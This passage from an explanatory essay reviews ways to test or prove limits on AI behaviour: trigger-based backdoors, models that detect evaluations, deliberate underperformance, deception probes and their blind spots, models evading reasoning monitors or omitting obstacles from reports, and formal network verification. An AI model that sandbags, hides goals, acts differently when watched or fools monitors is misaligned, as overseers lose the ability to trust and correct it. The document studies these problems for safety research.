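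If all 10,000 tests are clean, the rule of three supports a failure rate below 0.03% at 95% confidence. This bound is correct for the test mix, where the rate is 0.001%, but it does not apply to deployment, where the unsafe model fails half the time.

Adaptive testers choose each input in the light of earlier results, and they need not keep to the test mix. Srivastava's lower bound for them is

(εL/4)(1 − mε)

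In the same example, this is only about 0.000002. The proof places the triggers at random, so every input the testers could choose has the same small chance ε of being a trigger. Deployment inputs have the same chance on average, so the model rarely misbehaves in deployment either. The theorem therefore shows that a clever search cannot reliably find randomly placed triggers in a few tries, but not that adaptive testers face an error of 0.11.

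Srivastava's argument that a large gap between testing and deployment can survive adaptive testing assumes that someone in deployment knows something the testers do not. In the construction, a secret key makes trigger inputs easy to produce, and finding one without the key is computationally infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. Every deployment input can then be a trigger even though no practical test would find one. The construction also assumes that testers have no other way to run the function that checks for triggers. A separate result covers testers who can use a probe.

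These are all worst-case results about models that Srivastava constructs, and they do not show that ordinary training produces hidden triggers. They do show why a larger test set can be a poor substitute for a more representative one. In the example, 10,000 tests from the wrong mix of inputs miss the triggers 90.5% of the time, while five inputs drawn from real deployment would miss them only 3% of the time. Drawing tests from deployment does not work if the trigger is a sign that nobody is testing the model, because testers cannot reproduce that sign just by copying users' requests.

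## What if the quantity can only be inferred?

There is no agreed way to measure deceptive intent, capabilities that a model hides, or a model's awareness that it is being tested. Testers have to infer these from outputs or activations, so each measurement is uncertain, unlike a count of open subtasks.

### Two systems with the same record

A property is identifiable if systems that differ in it also differ in what testers can observe. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) applies this idea from statistics to AI alignment. A hypothesis about a model's alignment describes how the model would act in every possible situation. Testers can verify the hypothesis only if every rival hypothesis assigns a different probability to at least one possible test result.

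The main theorem assumes that testers see only finitely many situations, that a model may respond to cues that tend to accompany testing, and that two hypotheses agree in every tested situation but differ elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no analysis of the test results can show which hypothesis is true. This follows almost immediately from the last assumption, as in the argument about two agents whose lists match in every recorded run. But the cues give a reason to expect such pairs of hypotheses in practice, because the two can differ on whatever distinguishes a test from real use, not only on some obscure input. More tests of the same kind will never reveal that difference.

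In Santos-Grueiro's simulation, an agent crosses a ten-by-ten grid that contains deadly lava and a bridge. Blue guardrails always surround the bridge during tests, but only half the time in deployment. One agent always tries to avoid the lava. Another takes the safe path when it sees guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. Over 100,000 test episodes each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

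Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open language model, to output one label when its system prompt signalled an evaluation and another when it signalled deployment. The model chose the right label every time on new user requests. But when Santos-Grueiro reworded the system prompts, the model gave the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases and no valid label in two thirds of them. The experiment shows that such a model can exist, but this one was fragile, and testers who varied the wording of their prompts would have noticed something odd.

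A model can exploit the difference between tests and deployment only as far as it can detect it. Let I be the mutual information between what the model observes and whether it is in a test, measured in natural units. If half of all runs are tests, the probability of any given behaviour differs between tests and deployment by at most

√(2I)

If I is 0, there is no difference. If I is 0.005, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. To keep it below 0.1 points, a developer would need I below 0.0000005. What the model observes includes the tasks themselves, so this would require tests almost indistinguishable from real work.

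### Models that recognise tests

Current models often notice when they are being tested. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised safety tests and told researchers it would prefer them to be honest about what was happening.

In September 2026, OpenAI added a warning to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its technical report on the model, that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and should be considered alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found such awareness in 41.1% of samples when the model reasoned at length, according to the news site Forkast. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness, as quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and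 Sol*, a review of the card by Mowshowitz (2026). In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Figures like 41.1% are hard to interpret. Testers who count the samples in which a model's reasoning mentions a test miss any recognition that the model does not write down. They also need the rate in real use, because a mention does not prove that the model can tell tests from real jobs. A model that suspects a test in 41% of tests and in 41% of real jobs is only guessing. If the rates were 41% and 1%, the model could make a behaviour 40 percentage points more common in tests than in real jobs just by acting on its suspicion.

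### What an evaluator can tell apart

A hidden capability raises a related problem. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) starts from the idea that every agent, including an evaluator, groups together the inputs it cannot tell apart. These groups form its partition, and the agent's response to an input can depend only on the input's group.

Suppose an evaluator can tell red from green but not crimson from scarlet. A model that cannot tell red from green must give the same answer to both, so it fails any test that requires different answers. But a model that can tell crimson from scarlet can choose to treat them alike, and the evaluator then cannot distinguish it from a model that is unable to tell them apart. Passing every test can therefore show that the model draws all the distinctions the evaluator draws, but it cannot rule out that the model draws others. Mahran describes this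 as certifying a floor and never a ceiling. A cap on capability is a ceiling, so a model's behaviour can show that the model exceeds the cap but cannot confirm that it stays within it.

Harder questions do not solve this if a model exactly imitates a weaker one, because it gives the same answers the weaker model would. A more discerning evaluator can detect an imperfect imitation, but this shows only that the two models differ, not that either is hiding anything. Cryptographic constructions can hide a behaviour from every tester with realistic computing power.

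The theory covers only models that keep no memory between tests, and it doesn't address whether a model could actually compute the imitation. It also counts copying as telling inputs apart, so a language model that can repeat its prompt counts as telling every prompt apart, however little it understands. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the floor about what such a model can do.

Testers can get around exact imitation by changing the model. Mahran discusses experiments from 2025 in which Tice and colleagues added random noise to models' weights. In models given a system prompt to underperform, the noise raised scores significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. Mahran attributes this to the noise disrupting the concealment before it destroys the ability. A rise in the score is evidence of a hidden ability, but the lack of a rise doesn't rule one out, because on a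 difficult task the noise may destroy the ability first.

Testers can also use a probe to look inside the model, but the same asymmetry applies. Different readings for two inputs show that the model's internal states differ, but identical readings don't show that the states are the same. A probe that adds two activations gives 4 whether they are 3 and 1 or 1 and 3. A real linear probe reduces thousands of activations to one number, so a vast number of different states give the same reading. Whether deceptive and honest states give the same reading depends on the probe's training and later use.

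### How people train a probe

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, follow a recipe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025:

1. Pair factual statements with system prompts that tell the model either to be honest or to deceive, and label each example accordingly.
2. Run the model on the examples and record the activations at one layer, for five tokens shortly before the end of each statement.
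3. Fit a classifier, such as a logistic regression, that separates the two labels.
4. Score the model's answers to ordinary, harmless instructions, and set the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of them.

In use, the probe scores each token of an answer and averages the scores.

If the classifier fits well, a score of 0.9 means that about 90% of training examples with that score were labeled "deceptive", not that an answer is 90% deceptive. In this recipe, the label only records what the system prompt said. The probability that a score corresponds to also depends on how common lies are. If half of the training examples are deceptive but only one answer in 1,000 is deceptive in real use, and nothing else changes, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a probability of about 0.9%.

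The threshold is also easy to get wrong. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues found an error in the code that set the threshold, and the figure fell to 73.2% when they corrected it.

### From a score to a limit on deception

Suppose someone defines a true level of deception, d, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the probe's score, s, is always within 0.1 of d. A cap of 0.5 on s would then guarantee that d never exceeds 0.6. But finite tests cannot confirm that s is always within 0.1 of d, because that claim is itself a fixed cap on the difference between them. Even refuting it requires a case in which someone has established d without the probe. Labelled data can supply such cases only for the kinds of deception that researchers already know how to produce.

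The same problem affects limits on how often a model deceives. Let π be the share of runs that are deceptive, r the share of deceptive runs that the probe catches, and f the share of honest runs that it flags by mistake. The probe flags a share q of all runs, where

q = rπ + f(1 − π), so π = (q − f)/(r − f)

Suppose the probe flags 1.5% of runs, and 1% of honest runs are false alarms. The table shows how the answer depends on r.

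| Deceptive runs that the probe catches | Runs that are deceptive |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.56% |
| 10% | 5.6% |
| 2% | 50% |

More runs would measure q more precisely, but they would not show which row applies. Determining the row requires knowing r for the lies that occur in deployment.

### The price of 62,000 samples

Srivastava uses this correction to estimate the average harm a model causes in deployment, when the model misbehaves only on certain trigger inputs and a probe detects the triggers imperfectly. The quality of the probe, γ, is r − f. It is 0.8 if, for example, the probe catches 90% of triggers and wrongly flags 10% of other inputs. Srivastava's theorem gives a number of samples that should be enough to estimate the average harm to within ε, except with probability η:

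18/(γ²ε²) × ln(12/η)

With γ = 0.8, ε = 0.05 and η = 0.05, this is 11,250 × 5.48, or about 62,000 samples from deployment and the same number from the test mix. A probe with a quality of 0.1 would need 64 times as many from each, or about 3.9 million.

This result appears much better than Srivastava's bounds for black-box testing mostly because the evaluator with the probe may sample from deployment, which the black-box testers never see. If that evaluator can also measure the harm in each deployment sample, a plain average achieves the same accuracy with only about 740 samples and no probe.

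The proof also contains a mistake, because its formulas for correcting the harm estimates leave out how common triggers are. Suppose a tenth of deployment inputs are triggers, harm is 1 on triggers and 0 on other inputs, and the probe classifies 90% of each kind correctly. The true average harm is 0.1, but the formulas give about 0.012 even with unlimited samples, so the error exceeds the promised tolerance of 0.05. The figure of 62,000 may therefore be a reasonable indication of scale, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

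Even a corrected theorem would take γ as given, but a tester who has never seen the triggers cannot measure how many of them the probe catches.

### Deception probes on new kinds of lies

Researchers often report a probe's AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

The best results so far come from Hollinsworth and colleagues, who trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of data. Most were existing datasets to which they added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply. They then tested the probes on agents with hidden side tasks, a setting unlike most of the training data. In SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated workplaces, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's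 actions. In BashArena, a set of computer administration tasks, the AUROCs were 0.980 and 0.976. The advantage was clearer at a 1% false alarm rate. On the large model Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after a side task began than a monitor based on Kimi K3, another large model. Performance was still improving when the researchers ran out of training data.

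These numbers are probably somewhat better than the method would achieve in deployment. The researchers set the 1% thresholds using the test episodes, which nobody can do before deployment. In BashArena, vaguer questions produced too many false alarms, so they asked the agent directly whether it had worked towards a "hidden side task". They could choose such an apt question because they had planted the side tasks.

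They also tested eight models that they or other researchers had fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of them, about 0.82 on two that hid a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 on one that deliberately did badly at maths. A much simpler method did about as well on these models without reading their activations. It asked the model whether it was lying and compared the output probabilities of admitting and denying it. Its median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe.

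Seven of the eight models came from Cooney and colleagues, whose own probes had done much worse on their 13 models trained to lie. The table compares these models with the same base models prompted to lie. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5 here too.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, trained lies |
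|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| A probe that reads the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| A classifier of answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The first row shows why AUROC can mislead when enforcing a cap. An AUROC of 0.75 means that the probe ranked most lies above most honest answers. But a detector that passes 99% of honest answers and has a balanced accuracy of 0.52 catches only 5% of lies. Across 31 models of up to a trillion parameters, all the detectors did better at detecting prompted lies on more capable models. Nobody knows whether that also holds for trained lies. A language model that read the liars' written reasoning reached 0.82 on the trained models, but it had an advantage because the test included only lies that were visible in that reasoning.

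A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe that was trained on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) and then separated lies from truths perfectly in the other two. However, each subject had only 12 facts, and every lie followed the same template. *Rift* warns that the probe may have learned the template.

Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, studied lies that avoid this trap. In one dataset, models falsely deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. A standard probe on Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.12 on these lies, so it usually scored honest answers higher than the lies. A similar probe at a middle layer ranked the answers well but flagged none of the lies at the usual threshold.

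Wording explains much of the result here too. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 on this dataset, without reading any activations. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared 78 lies and 112 honest replies that all consisted of the sentence "I do not know the answer." In this comparison, detectors built from role-play as honest and deceptive characters did no better on Llama than random directions.

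They had more success with a detector built from 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, each followed by the same scripted denial. It separated lies from identically worded honest replies on two of four models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. Across the wider benchmark, none of six detectors caught more than 47% of the lies on any model when the researchers let them wrongly flag 1% of the honest answers in each dataset.

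### When the probe and the label disagree

Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.63 on the model that did badly at maths on purpose. They argue that this may reflect a wrong label rather than a failure of the probe. The model was trained to underperform and to deny it, but this does not guarantee that it represents itself as having that goal when someone asks. When they put an example of the underperformance into the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93.

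They give a similar explanation for a model they trained to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs. When the system prompt named a business customer, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials, with 2% false alarms. When it named a free user, the probe caught 2%. The researchers suggest that the model takes on a different persona for free users, one with no such goal to deny. If so, the probe worked correctly both times. But a developer who tested only with free users would have seen low scores from a model that would mislead its business customers.

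Both explanations are plausible, but anyone could defend a faulty probe in the same way. To decide between them, researchers need evidence of what the model believes that is independent of the probe. Cooney and colleagues point out that this is circular, because establishing a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore build test cases only from lies they can already detect by some means.

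Indirect evidence helps. Cooney and colleagues trained a model to believe that its user was a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When they asked it to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it chose the feminine form of the verb. Their models based on Qwen 3.6 27B used the hidden belief in 78% of such indirect tests. An earlier model by other researchers was also meant to believe that its user was female, but it assumed a male user 23% of the time. Labels based on its supposed belief would therefore often have been wrong.

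Deceptive intent is harder to label than false belief. Smith and colleagues compare it with deception in animals. A stick insect misleads predators with its body, and an opossum plays dead by instinct, but a poker player bluffs because of what an opponent will think. A model that gives wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice may be closer to the opossum, and a detector that works on such a model may not work on one that deceives strategically. To tell which kind of model they have, researchers would have to change what the model has reason to think about the user's beliefs and see whether its behaviour changes too.

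A report can mislead by omission without containing a false statement, so a detector of falsehoods can miss it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did.

### Does internal access remove the obstacle?

Srivastava writes that white-box probing "bypasses the black-box detection barrier" and that the remaining problem is the accuracy of the probe. The strongest support for this view comes from Hollinsworth and colleagues, who studied two models that gave matching denials, one of them true and the other false. The models could not be told apart from their transcripts, but the probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. Internal access can therefore reveal a property that cannot be identified from transcripts.

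Smith and colleagues, by contrast, consider the lack of trustworthy labelled examples the main bottleneck in deception-detection research. Santos-Grueiro likewise calls it an open problem to show that an internal feature reflects robust alignment and not just test-specific behaviour. On this view, once researchers have access to a system's internals, the obstacle is validating the instrument rather than finding the misbehaviour.

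How much that matters depends on the purpose. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors will be one useful auditing tool among several, from a strong hope, that they will support confident claims about beliefs, such as a probability of at least 95% that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. A monitor that catches more sabotage than its rivals is worth having even if nobody knows exactly what it detects. A cap on deception requires the strong hope to come true, because it also covers the runs that the probe does not flag. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current methods are far from supporting such claims, and the failures on new kinds of lies support this conclusion.

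Combining instruments can narrow the gap. Mahran proves that a model that controls one source of evidence can hide only what all the other sources miss, provided the evaluator checks the sources against each other and the model cannot influence the others. A log that the model cannot edit meets the second condition. A probe meets it only if the model cannot shape the activations the probe reads, and training could teach a model to shape them. Cooney and colleagues did not train their models to evade the detectors, but they call such training an important next step.

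## Can a limit be proved from the weights, or built into the system?

Logs and probes only give readings from actual runs. But a finished network's weights determine its activations on every input, so a proof from the weights can confirm a fixed cap, which no collection of readings could do. Developers can also build in a cap that the system cannot exceed.

### Bounds for a small network

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and computes

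h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

q = h₁ + h₂

Bound propagation computes a range for each number in a network from the ranges of the numbers before it. The simplest version is interval arithmetic. Here x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 2. The range of h₂ is the same, so q is at most 4.

This bound is correct but too high. h₁ and h₂ can't both reach 2, because h₁ does so only if x₂ is 1 and h₂ only if x₂ is −1. Interval arithmetic ignores their shared dependence on x₂, so it can't prove that q never exceeds 3, although this is true.

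Splitting the inputs into cases gives the exact answer, because q follows a simple formula in each case.

| x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | Formula for q | q is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not negative | Not negative | 2x₁ | 2 |
| Not negative | Negative | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| Negative | Not negative | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| Negative | Negative | 0 | 0 |

The maximum is 2, which proves the cap of 3. But a network with n such neurons can have up to 2ⁿ cases, so large networks need a method that takes less computation.

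One option is to replace each ReLU with a line that lies above it. For any s between −2 and 2, ReLU(s) is at most s/2 + 1. Adding the lines for h₁ and h₂ cancels the x₂ terms and leaves q ≤ x₁ + 2, which proves a cap of 3 without splitting into cases. This method would not prove a cap of 2.5.

Four tests would also have been enough for this network. The function q is convex, which means that its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. A convex function on a square has its maximum at a corner, and the corners give 2, 2, 0 and 0. As with the complete test suites, the tests confirm the cap only because someone has proved a fact about the formula. Most networks are not convex, since later layers can subtract the outputs of earlier ones. For example, 5 − 5·ReLU(x₁) − 5·ReLU(−x₁) is 0 at all four corners but 5 in the middle.

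### What verifiers can prove

Programs called verifiers apply these methods to larger networks. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains that verification is NP-hard, so verifiers that handle large networks are usually sound but incomplete. Like interval arithmetic with the cap of 3, they may fail to prove a true property.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round of an annual competition for verifiers, in which 13 tools worked on 3,618 problems involving 553 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting into cases. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a violation in 1,182. The runner-up, which two developers built in two months with Claude Code, settled 3,108.

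The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, but only 18 cases concern it. The task in those cases is to determine whether slightly altering a particular image, in anything from one pixel to all of them, can change its label. Many of the other cases also concern small changes to one input. The competition also includes two vision transformers, but their designers kept them to fewer than 80,000 parameters, replaced the usual normalisation with a simpler kind, and allowed each pixel value to change by only 1/255 of its range.

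Some properties cover every input in a system's range. In one group of cases, a verifier must prove that a controller meets a safety condition in every state the specification allows. These networks have two to six input variables and a few thousand parameters. In another group, the property covers a whole square of inputs, and the networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two input variables. The number of input variables seems to matter more than the number of parameters, as it did when Lipschitz constants were used to cover a space with tests.

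A proof can leave out much of a system, as it does with the competition's text classifiers. Each classifier reads 30 numbers that represent a sentence, and a verifier must prove that it gives the right label to every point in a box around the numbers for certain sentences. The proof doesn't cover the separate language model that turns sentences into those numbers.

Verifiers can also be wrong. One of the better tools gave 94 incorrect or unsupported answers, and even the winner gave one. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require each tool to supply a proof that another program can check.

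### Exact numbers and rounded numbers

Most proofs about networks treat the networks' numbers as exact, but computers round. In a common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so a computer that works from left to right gives 0 for 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. In a 64-bit format it gives 1. The order of operations also matters, because 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both formats.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that a verifier can correctly bound the exact value of a sum and still miss a value that the deployed program returns. Graphics processors do many additions in parallel, in an order that can vary from run to run. Every verifier tested in the paper missed some behaviour that depended on the order or precision of the arithmetic.

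In the competition, a tool that reports a violation must supply an input that causes it. Ladner and colleagues then use a fixed program to run the network on that input. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the result does not count against a tool that reported a proof. Two tools can therefore give opposite answers to the same borderline case without either losing points.

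If a deployed program always performs the same operations in the same order, interval arithmetic that follows that order and its rounding rules gives bounds that hold for the program. A proof can also leave a margin for rounding. If rounding is proved to change q by at most 0.01, a proof that the exact q never exceeds 2.99 shows that the computed q never exceeds 3. Rounding doesn't affect the agent's list of subtasks, because computers add small whole numbers exactly.

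### Texts of any length

A proof by induction can cover texts of every length, which a verifier can't do by following each text token by token, because longer texts take longer to follow. State-space models, such as Mamba, process text of any length with an internal state of fixed size. In the simplest ones, each step replaces each number h in the state with ah + u, where a is the fraction of h that the model keeps and u depends on the new token.

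Suppose a is always between 0 and 0.9, and u is always between −1 and 1. If h is between −10 and 10 at one step, then at the next step its size is at most 0.9 × 10 + 1, which is 10. Since h starts at 0, it stays between −10 and 10 however long the run is.

*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) uses the same idea to derive bounds for stacks of such layers. The bounds cover a passage repeated any number of times before a document, even if every copy differs slightly, and the amount of computation needed does not depend on the number of copies. A version that covers every text made from a given set of tokens was informative mainly when the set had one token, so the method is still far from giving a useful bound for all texts. The proofs also assume exact arithmetic.

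Xie and Alanwar also give an example in which interval arithmetic finds no limit, although one exists. The state is a point defined by two numbers. Each step rotates the point and moves it about 15% closer to the origin, then adds a small input. The point never gets further from the origin than 4.7 times the largest input. But interval arithmetic uses a box to enclose the point's possible positions, and after each rotation it takes a larger box to enclose the rotated one. The bounds grow by 20% per step, reaching about 200 million times the largest input after 100 steps. Using discs instead of boxes gives a limit of 4.7 times the largest input, because a disc stays the same size and shape when rotated. So a calculated bound that grows forever doesn't show that the quantity itself is unlimited.

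### Proofs that use an explanation

These verifiers work from the formula alone, regardless of what the network has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead first worked out how a network works, then used that explanation to shorten the proof.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention layer, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so it is feasible to test them all and measure each model's exact accuracy. The average was 99.92%.

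The transformers pay more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Adding 1 to a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. Because attention takes a weighted average, a transformer that is right on certain simpler inputs must also be right on more complicated ones. To prove that it is right on 12, 40, 7, 23, for example, it is enough to check inputs that have a maximum of 40, end in 23 and contain at most one of 12 and 7, such as 12, 40, 12, 23. Shorter proofs can also assume the worst about numbers far below the maximum, because those numbers get very little attention.

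| Proof | Approximate operations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also assume the worst about small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder treatment of errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

Some other short proofs guaranteed a useless accuracy of only about 0.0003%. A random sample of 10,000 inputs would have supported a figure within about 1.2 percentage points of the measured accuracy, at 95% confidence. The proofs guarantee less, but they hold with certainty.

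Unexplained errors are the main obstacle to proofs about longer computations. Gross and colleagues tried simplifying several of the transformer's matrices separately. Each simplification introduced a small error, but the proof had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. In a network with many layers, such errors could accumulate from layer to layer.

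Later work has used proofs to judge explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how to turn an explanation of a model into a program that computes a guaranteed bound on the model's performance. A more faithful explanation should give a tighter bound or a shorter proof.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied formal bounds to GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They studied two attention heads in its first layer that earlier researchers had identified as attending to repeated names. For 60 sentences, they tried to prove that small changes to the vectors representing the tokens would not alter which token each head attended to most. For the smallest changes they tested, they succeeded on all 60 sentences for one head but only one sentence for the other, although both heads appeared to do the same job.

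These neighbourhoods are too small for the proofs to cover any other sentence. By Zhang and colleagues' calibration, even changes two to four times larger covered only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token. After the first layer, the method also relies on an error term that the researchers estimate from samples and multiply by a safety factor. This may work well in practice, but it doesn't prove a limit, and neither does a Lipschitz constant estimated from tests.

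### Estimating rare failures from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to avoid the worst-case assumptions by estimating how often a network fails instead of proving that it never does. Like a proof, the estimate comes from the weights, so it doesn't depend on a failure appearing in a sample.

For example, we can calculate the average of q in the small network with h₁ and h₂ without running the network on any input. If x₁ and x₂ are now independent draws from a standard bell curve, then x₁ + x₂ also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of √2, and the average of its ReLU is 1/√π, or about 0.564. The same is true of x₁ − x₂, so the average of q is about 1.128.

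In a deeper network, the next layer's inputs no longer follow a bell curve exactly. ARC's method, cumulant propagation, tracks the averages at each layer, how the neurons vary together, and further corrections for departures from a bell curve. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) tests the method on simple layered networks with random weights. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The paper also proves that, for networks of a fixed depth with certain activation functions, the method's advantage over sampling grows in proportion to the width.

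The method has a larger advantage for rare events. In Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, it sometimes estimated a probability of 1 in 100N to within 30%, using as much computation as N samples. For example, it might use the computation of a million runs to estimate the probability of a failure that happens once in 100 million runs. A million actual runs would probably contain no failures, and the rule of three could then only bound the rate at 3 in a million.

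However, such an estimate can be wrong about a particular network because it depends on unproved assumptions. Suppose two neurons each have a 15.9% chance of exceeding 1, and an estimator treats them as independent. It would estimate a 2.5% chance that both exceed 1. If both neurons compute the same thing, the true chance is 15.9%, about six times as high. An estimator that tracked how the two vary together could correct this mistake but might miss a more complicated relationship. The theorem by Wu and colleagues limits the average error over random networks, not the error for each one.

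Training creates many such relationships, but the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) successful results are for untrained networks. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to watch a network during training, record each new structure as it forms, and pass this information to the estimator as "advice". Developers could then train the network to reduce its estimated chance of catastrophic failure. The essay acknowledges that ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to use such advice. ARC would also need a mathematical description of the inputs people will send and of what counts as a catastrophe.

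Even a very good estimate would support a limit on a probability, not a fixed cap.

### Limits that hold by construction

Some parts of a system limit a quantity whatever the rest of the system does. After a standard normalisation layer, for example, a vector's d entries average 0 and their squares add up to at most d. If one entry is z, the others must add up to −z, so their squares add up to at least z²/(d − 1), and z² is therefore at most d − 1. In GPT-2 small, d is 768, so no entry can exceed √767, or about 27.7, on any text. Zhang and colleagues use this limit in their proofs, after adjusting for each layer's learned scale and shift.

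A proof from the weights can also settle whether a transformer's activations are bounded, which no finite record can do. Many transformers normalise the vector that enters each layer and add the layer's output to a running total. Suppose the normalised vectors have 4,096 entries and a length of at most 64. Suppose also that an attention layer's output is at most 10 times as long as its longest input vector, and a feedforward layer's at most 100 times as long as its input. With 32 layers of each kind, the length of the running total can grow by at most 32 × (640 + 6,400), or 225,280. The length of the text makes no difference, because attention takes a weighted average of vectors, which can't be longer than the longest of them. The starting vectors come from a finite table, so they have a maximum length too. The activations are therefore bounded, but this bound is far too high to help a developer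 who wants to keep them below 100.

Fixed memory also sets a limit, but that limit may apply only to the recorded value, not to the quantity being tracked. An eight-bit counter can't hold a number above 255, and on many machines adding 1 to 255 gives 0. If such a counter tracked an agent's open subtasks, its value would stay within a cap of 255 even with 256 subtasks open.

A step budget limits anything that grows at a known rate. If an agent starts with an empty list, opens at most 4 subtasks per step and must stop after 12 steps, its list never exceeds 48 subtasks. In the running example, a budget of 1,000 steps would ensure that no run continues after the testers stop watching, though they would still have tried only 3,000 tasks. If the agent can save unfinished work and start a new run, the budget limits each run but not the whole job.

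Developers can also clip an activation, for example by replacing any value above 100 with 100. They can do the same for a direction, meaning a particular weighted sum of many activations. If the sum is 7 and the limit is 5, the software subtracts just enough along that direction to bring the sum down to 5. In 2026, researchers set a minimum along what they call the "assistant axis", a direction associated with a language model's usual character as a helpful assistant, to keep the activations from drifting too far from that character. The minimum holds by construction at the layers where the software applies it, but developers still have to test whether it improves the model's behaviour.

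Clipping a proxy can cap it without limiting the quantity it stands for. The score of a linear probe for lying depends on a single weighted sum, so a developer could clip that sum and guarantee that the score never crosses its threshold on any input, including those where the model lies. Later layers might still use other signs of the lie, and the developer would have lost the probe's warning.

### The fifty-first entry

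A list of subtasks is easier to limit than an activation, because ordinary code controls it. Suppose the list starts with no open subtasks and the code rejects any new subtask when 50 are already open. The code then adds a subtask only when at most 49 are open, so each addition brings the total to at most 50. By induction, the list never exceeds 50 open subtasks on any task.

The proof holds only if nothing else can increase the number of open subtasks, which has to be checked in the code. For example, if the agent can reopen a completed subtask, the code must apply the limit there too. If several sub-agents share the list, two of them might each read a count of 49 open subtasks and add another at the same moment, making 51. To prevent this, the code must check the length and add the entry as one operation that nothing can interrupt.

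Once someone has proved these facts, the testers no longer need their 3,000 runs to confirm the cap. They can still use the runs to learn how often the agent reaches the limit and what it does when the code rejects a subtask.

The agent might write the rejected subtask in a text file, or combine twelve subtasks into one entry called "finish the remaining items". It might also hand some of the work to a sub-agent that has its own list, or keep the subtask in its context, the text that the model reads at each step. The list would still satisfy the specification, but the agent might have 200 things left to do. The proof is enough if the developer just wanted a short list, but the list's length is only a proxy for how much work the agent has taken on, and the hard limit may have made it a worse proxy.

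### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want proofs to cover an AI system's effects on the world, as well as numbers inside it. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a framework called Guaranteed Safe AI, with three parts: a mathematical model of how the system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model.

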